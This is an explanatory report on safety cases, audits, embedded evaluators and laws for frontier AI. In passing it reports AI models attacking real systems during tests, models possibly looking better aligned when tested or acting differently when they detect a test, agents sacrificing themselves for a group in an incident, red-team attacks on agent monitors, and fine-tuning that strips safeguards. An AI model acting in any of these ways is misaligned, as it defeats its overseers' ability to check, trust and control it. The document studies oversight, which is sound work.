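The claims depend heavily on one another. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving signs the company would notice. Several later claims rely on the absence of such signs as evidence that a problem doesn't exist. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary on the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

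Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he rejects two others. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its defences would limit the harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. He replies that the company has probably not defended against misalignment it has failed to detect. He also doubts that the report's eight ways for misalignment to cause a catastrophe cover enough of the possibilities. He questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice worse behaviour, because it did not notice that its models were attacking real systems during tests until it searched its records after events at OpenAI.

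In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. According to The Next Web, Anthropic held that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a company could be right about the current risk and still prepare too late for the next model.

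Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether its evidence is accurate.

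The August report also includes a review by Claude. Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared his concern that training may have made the models look better aligned in tests than they are. An examiner should give little weight to praise from the system under examination, but people can check the flaws it points out. The public cannot do so in one case, because Claude read about an incident that Anthropic removed entirely from the published version.

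### How company frameworks score on assurance

A company should decide what a safety case has to show before writing it. Many AI companies set this out in safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the precautions the company will take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

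Scores were especially low, with a median of 6%, for assurance processes, which are meant to show that a company will not lose control of a model. One criterion asked for evidence that these processes meet the company's own thresholds, and no company provided it. Eleven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored 50% because it listed what its safeguards should achieve, such as preventing a model from carrying out tasks autonomously, but Stelling and colleagues considered these goals rather than measurable thresholds. Only Google DeepMind earned substantial credit for recognising that assurance processes rest on assumptions, and it didn't list the assumptions behind each process.

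The study scored only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it commits to in its framework. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, for instance, contain far more argument and evidence than any of the 12 frameworks required. Even so, vague commitments weaken a safety case, because they let the developer wait until it has seen the results to decide what it needs to prove.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but do not meet the new one, though it said it held this judgment about Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it ignores other ways a model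 could help threat actors. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants companies to meet a much higher standard before they change a rule in response to a model they are about to release.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel leaking onto a hot pipe most likely caused the fire. The Nimrod's recent safety case was supposed to find such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

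Frontier developers could easily make the same mistake, since each new model resembles earlier ones that caused no catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave's findings and a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that examiners may not notice the omissions. They suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" against each safety case, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. They also want regulators to fund these experts, so that at least as much effort goes into finding problems as into defending the system.

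Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, which Haddon-Cave meant to replace safety cases, not supplement them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a second document would be useless for AI. METR's reviews already do some of what a risk case would do. In them, METR has identified a threshold that Anthropic may have crossed, which the company had little incentive to point out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, which should make later challenges better informed.

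### False precision

Numbers can make a weak case look rigorous. The 61% in the biological weapons example seems precise, but it comes from five guesses. If each guess is five percentage points too high, the result falls to 46%, and no expert can reliably tell 85% confidence from 80% in a claim that nobody has tested many times. Small errors matter even more when the developer is trying to show a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

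Describing probabilities in words avoids the appearance of precision but makes mistakes harder to find. If readers are told that one event is unlikely, and that another is unlikely even if the first happens, they can't tell whether the probability of both is 10% or 0.1%. A developer could instead give ranges, explain where each comes from and show which step changes the result most. In the example, raising the figure for the test tasks from 85% to 95% would increase the total by about seven points, whereas perfect grading would add about one. An examiner could use this to decide where to ask for more evidence, even without trusting the total.

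### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They list hazards early and change the design to remove or reduce them. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in tests. In most AI safety cases, by contrast, developers argue at release that they looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find enough to stop the release.

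They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The lift engineer missed the same step when she tested only a new cable.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards, deception by the model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and describes controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, they reason that a developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and names someone to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach would make the developer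 consider precautions much earlier. But the example doesn't show how much risk each precaution removes. Without such evidence, a case that covers a system's whole life can also become a paperwork exercise.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developers who make a proper safety case do collect evidence about risks throughout development. They have a point about good safety cases, but a company that must publish a favourable conclusion to release a product still has a reason to look harder for evidence that supports that conclusion than for evidence against it.

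### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Until recently, an examiner could assume that whoever wrote a good safety case understood the system. AI can now write a convincing safety case in minutes, and an executive under pressure to release a model may approve the case without following its reasoning. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing people's understanding separately from the safety case.

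One method for checking that a decision-maker understands a safety case has two parts. The "Understanding Basis" is a check of whether the argument is consistent, rests on facts, uses simplifications that are accurate enough for the decision, and fits what outside experts know. In the "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide, and supports this by explaining it, reasoning from it, predicting what would happen in new situations, challenging it and revising it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. An assessor might ask, for example, whether the decision-maker would still approve a release if the monitoring system missed one in five harmful actions.

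Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and its safety case, which suggests that the exercise can improve a design as well as its documents. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which frontier developers don't currently give customers. They devised tests for the personal statement, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether the tests can tell an executive who understands a safety case from one who has rehearsed the answers.

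## Who checks the developer, and how long a certificate stays valid

Before the public can rely on a safety case, someone other than the developer has to check it, as in a third-party audit of the developer's claims and practices. The auditors need access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. Someone must also have the power to act on that result. The FAA can refuse or suspend an aircraft maker's certificate, but most organisations that examine frontier models, including Britain's AI Security Institute, work by agreement with the developer and cannot stop a release.

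### What each kind of access can support

An auditor with query-only (black-box) access sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, as a customer would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because queries give concrete evidence about the system and work on any type of model. They also expose fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access would. However, a frontier model may answer differently when it detects a test, so the paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

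Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send a model requests and read its answers. Someone who has the model's parameters can calculate which change to a request would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which help them trace a failure to its cause and decide what to test next.

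Suppose a model refuses 10,000 dangerous requests. An auditor with query-only access can report the refusals, but can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer or has it and refuses anyway. With access to the parameters, the auditor could train the model to stop refusing, and might find that it knows the answers. From the training records, the auditor might learn that the developer had trained the model on those same 10,000 requests, which would make the refusals poor evidence about how it handles other requests. An employee might mention that one large customer uses a version without the filters.

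In the table below, each row adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | The product refused these requests | The model lacks the ability to help |
| Queries with safeguards off | The model failed these tasks without its filters | The model isn't hiding an ability |
| Parameters | Further training and internal study revealed no hidden ability | The developer didn't train the model on the test |
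| Training data and records | The test questions were new to the model | Staff follow the company's written rules |
| Staff, logs and internal documents | The company followed its release process this time | The company has no undisclosed models |

Deeper access also increases the damage a leak could do. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk by having auditors work on company premises, or by running the auditors' programs on company computers so that the model's parameters never leave the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial by Anthropic and AISI of a system that protects the secrets of both sides, but the trial had covered only small systems that were not in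 commercial use.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditors investigated and what they accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to one system and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
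| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, incident records and staff in several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
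| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test. They might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding covers one system and one search, and is little evidence about the rest of the company. At level 2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, though a company has the most reason to deceive them when a valuable model looks dangerous.

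Level 3 would catch most deception, though Brundage and colleagues admit that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. Level 4 is for such cases, and they suggest it could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible, but thought that with enough investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. To rule out secret training runs, auditors would have to account for how a company uses its computing power, using records the company can't forge. At level 4, auditors would also need chips that can prove what they have run.

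Money is probably not the main obstacle. Rough estimates put the cost of a level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit at $1 million or more, and the higher levels at several million dollars a year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year between them.

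### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic made that agreement after Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would also have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

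Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. A company may use a model internally for months before release, when a misaligned model could already do harm, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it benefits if companies agree, but the events of 2026 support its argument. Apollo points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

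Evaluators had already done some work of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Sending queries to a public model would not have revealed these weaknesses.

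The new access began on October 15, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies. These terms are still clearly better than those under which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, although it removed nothing.

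METR published two documents in November 2026 that relied on different levels of access to Anthropic. In one, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using queries and some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one at tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The document refers readers to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for a broader view. That assessment draws on much more internal information, though readers may still not see all of it.

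METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in that assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could describe the gaps, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It says much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might well have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't see it and have to rely on METR's judgment.

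Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accepted standards, but AI companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She also thinks that nobody can develop standards while experts give their opinions without showing the evidence.

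OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may, however, say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

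### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic chose its evaluators and pays one of them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the evaluator Accenture, a consulting firm, is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet. By December 15, 2026, it plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

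On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Russell and Narayanan. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, a condition Accenture doesn't seem to meet. It also says their funding should continue after an unflattering report.

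METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its critics are more concerned about its personal ties to AI companies and its need for access than about its funding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

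*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members often share staff and depend on donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the forum's conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't remove an evaluator's worry about not being invited back after a harsh report.

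METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's view of its early warning threshold despite these ties, but both rated the overall risk as low, so the dispute did not threaten a release. An embedded evaluator's independence will face a harder test when it concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

Ordinary rules for auditors are difficult to apply in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors often have to limit their income from any one client to 10% or 15% of their total fees. A firm would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there are few frontier developers. Many people with the right skills also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require others on the team to disclose theirs. At level 3, they would also bar the company from paying its auditors.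 If all developers paid a levy and a public body assigned the auditors, a company would neither pay its auditors directly nor choose them.

Even well-funded, independent evaluators would have limited influence if companies could ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little effect on decisions about frontier development. Embedded evaluators have only a contract and the right to publish, without the legal authority that a bank supervisor has.

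### What certificates already on sale attest

Companies can already pay a private firm to certify their AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which they manage their work on AI. The firm reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one.

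The standard requires an organisation to assess its risks, but the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It also decides which of the suggested controls it needs, and gives reasons for leaving out the others. Auditors check whether it has a suitable process and follows it, but they don't test a model against a fixed limit. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one would accept a hundred times as much risk as the other.

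A buyer can still learn something from the certificate, because a company that kept no records and had nobody in charge of AI risks would struggle to get one. But the certificate is not evidence about how a model behaves. A buyer could not tell from Anthropic's certificate whether a Claude model would attack real computers during a test, as several did in 2026.

### How a finding expires

A management system may change little in three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes significantly. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, promptly examine each new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the model's everyday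 behaviour for changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

New tools can matter as much as a new version of the model. An assistant that can only draft payment instructions may be harmless, but it becomes much riskier once someone connects it to a bank account. Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes.

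Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than 20 cents. A certificate for the original model wouldn't apply to the fine-tuned one.

A finding can go out of date just because more agents are in use. Suppose auditors have shown that an agent takes a seriously harmful action in at most 1 in 10 million tasks. If 1,000 agents each do 100 tasks a day, that limit allows one such action every 100 days. With a million agents, it allows ten a day. Large groups may also behave in ways that a single agent doesn't. As Amodei describes, agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident sacrificed themselves for the group's success, which a test of one agent would not have shown. A certificate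 could deal with both problems by stating the largest number of agents it covers.

An expiry date on a certificate is useful only if someone can take the product out of use. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world after its second crash, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch the model off. When a developer lets people download the parameters, nobody can recall the copies. An examiner would have to consider in advance everything that people might do with the model, including removing its safeguards. A control argument would therefore fail, and the developer would need an inability argument that holds even if people use tools that don't exist yet.

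### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies change some certified AI products without applying again. A company applying to sell medical software can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and how it will control the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI two years later.

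Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner. It could release the new version only if that version still found at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to apply again, because that would be a new use.

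Such a plan works because the company can say in advance what will change and what must stay the same. The developer of a frontier model usually can't do this for its next model, because it trains that model partly to gain new abilities and often discovers what they are only by testing. The model also has no stated use that would limit the changes. A new generation of models is therefore more like a new product than an update, and needs a new examination.

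Smaller changes would suit a plan better. A developer might retrain a filter to recognise new wordings of dangerous requests, as long as the filter still blocks every attack in a fixed collection. It might also move a model to different chips or increase the number of agents up to an agreed limit. The regulator could also list changes that would suspend the certificate until someone had examined them, such as agents gaining control of money or a model scoring much higher on hacking tests.

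Regulators could apply the FDA's method almost unchanged to products built on frontier models for a single purpose. But if the model's developer replaced it without warning, a hospital's certified software could change overnight. The software company would need a contract that let it keep the old model until the new one had passed its tests.

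## What current and proposed laws ask developers to show

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States do not certify frontier models as safe. The laws that the EU and some American states have passed mostly require developers to assess their own models, describe how they do so and report serious incidents. A developer that does all this may release a model even if nobody can show that it is safe.

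The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testing leaves it unclear whether a new model could materially help someone make a biological weapon. Under approval regulation, the developer could not release the model because it had not shown that the model was safe. Under most current laws, the developer could release it, and a government that wanted to stop the release would need its own evidence.

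The table compares the main laws with two voluntary arrangements and two proposed bills. Anthropic drafted one bill, and the other is the *AI Threat Prevention Act* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Regime | What must be shown | To whom | When | If it isn't shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | The product meets rules on risk, data, accuracy and human oversight | Often only the company's own staff, sometimes an outside body | Before sale | The company may not sell the product, and risks a fine |
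| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer has tested the model and reduced large-scale risks | The Commission's AI Office | Around release, and on request | Fines, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer has a safety framework and follows it | The public and state officials | At release and after incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
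| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | As in California, with faster incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, with a yearly audit from 2028 | The public, state officials and an independent auditor | During each year of operation | Civil penalties |
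| White House accord | The company's internal controls work | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | During training and use | No legal consequence |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Nothing, but the developer lets the institute test the model | The institute | Usually before release | No legal consequence |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge | Before or after release | The model stays available |
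| AI Threat Prevention Act | The model has been through independent safety testing | Independent testers | Before use or release | The developer may not use or release the model |

### High-risk products in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for products with risky uses and for general-purpose models. Only the rules for products lead to anything like a certificate. They cover listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, along with AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling such a product, a company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements.

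A company that uses a frontier model to build a tool for ranking job applicants must identify and reduce the risks to applicants, check its data for bias, keep logs and make sure that a person can overrule the tool. The tool must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The company then signs a declaration that the tool complies and attaches the CE mark, and the law doesn't require an outside check first for hiring tools.

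Some products do need an outside examiner. A company that sells a system for identifying people by their faces must use one unless it has fully applied official standards. AI inside a medical device goes through the same assessment as the device, often with an outside examiner involved. These examiners issue certificates that last up to four or five years, depending on the kind of product. A substantial change to the product requires a new assessment, unless the company planned and documented the change at the first assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's change plans for medical software.

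The company carries the burden of proof, and for a product with one stated use it can produce much of the evidence today. For example, it can run the hiring tool on thousands of past applications and compare the rankings for men and women. Knowing when the results are good enough is harder, because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the lack of standards was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the rules. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the delay for listed uses at sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028.

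### General-purpose models in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They do not have to put the models themselves through a conformity assessment. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

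Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A signatory must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines levels of risk in advance and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model, usually with some outside evaluators, and writes a report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should normally receive the report by the time the model goes on sale. Signatories promise not to proceed if a model doesn't meet their own criteria.

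This is close to a requirement to submit a safety case. Developers can produce the report today because they choose the criteria, and looser criteria require them to show less. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning, but the developer can release the model without waiting for its agreement.

The Commission has stronger powers after release. It can demand documents, examine a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore bears the burden of showing that it has done the required work, but the model stays on the market until the Commission finds grounds to restrict or withdraw it.

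The Commission first used these powers to demand information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The demand came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents in October as the first test of whether the EU would enforce the rules. The Commission also faced criticism at home for acting slowly and with too few resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

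Some public statements made the European rules sound more like certification than they are. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models in September 2026, after Amodei had also called for slower development. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* summarised the Commission's position as a demand that companies prove "safety compliance" to operate in the region. A developer can prove compliance by showing that it ran the tests, wrote the reports and kept its promises, but it could do all of that for a model that later causes a catastrophe. In Brinsa's similarly narrow description, regulators want to know which organisations can produce evidence of compliance when asked.

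### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law responds to two risks: acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and serious harm may occur while lawmakers wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and officials gain some ability to check what the companies say.

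The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which covers part of the period before release. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

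SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves one of several listed causes, such as a model evading its developer's control. The law sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. A company could estimate the chance at 1 in 100 a year, publish that figure and release the model without breaking the law, as long as its framework allowed this.

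Developers can therefore comply today. The state's attorney general has to prove a violation, for example that a company ignored its framework or made a misleading statement about its risks. Clear commitments in the framework make this easier, but Stelling and colleagues gave the median company framework a score of only 18%. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Small changes in wording can matter a lot, as when Anthropic went from describing models that could "significantly help" weapon makers to describing models that could "functionally substitute" for experts.

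Ziosi calls SB 53 a first step, and thinks California needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure the government hears about serious incidents. She notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

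The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by banning large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor and legislators removed the ban in amendments they agreed on when she signed the bill that December. Under the ban, a developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model without state approval, and the state would then have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. The bill set no figure, so the court would have had to decide what level of risk counted as unreasonable.

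Illinois went further than California and New York in requiring outside checks on developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can already check whether a company follows its written procedures, as they do for ISO/IEC 42001. To support a claim that a model is safe, they would also need a standard to judge the model against, and Cotra's objection that no such standard exists would still apply. The Illinois audits might help create one, because auditors who repeat the work every year need a consistent way to do it.

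### The White House accord

The US government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

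A company could produce most of this evidence now. METR, for example, found weaknesses in monitoring systems during its exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives the government no role in judging the results. If an auditor found that a company's controls did not work, the board could still allow a release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord does not rule out later laws, and its signatories disagree about how much it achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

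### Britain's testing without legal powers

Britain has some of the most experienced government testers but no law on frontier AI. AISI tests many models before release because developers let it. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer assume it will get early access.

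In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined what a British law would need to contain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of powers to halt a deployment. Another is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

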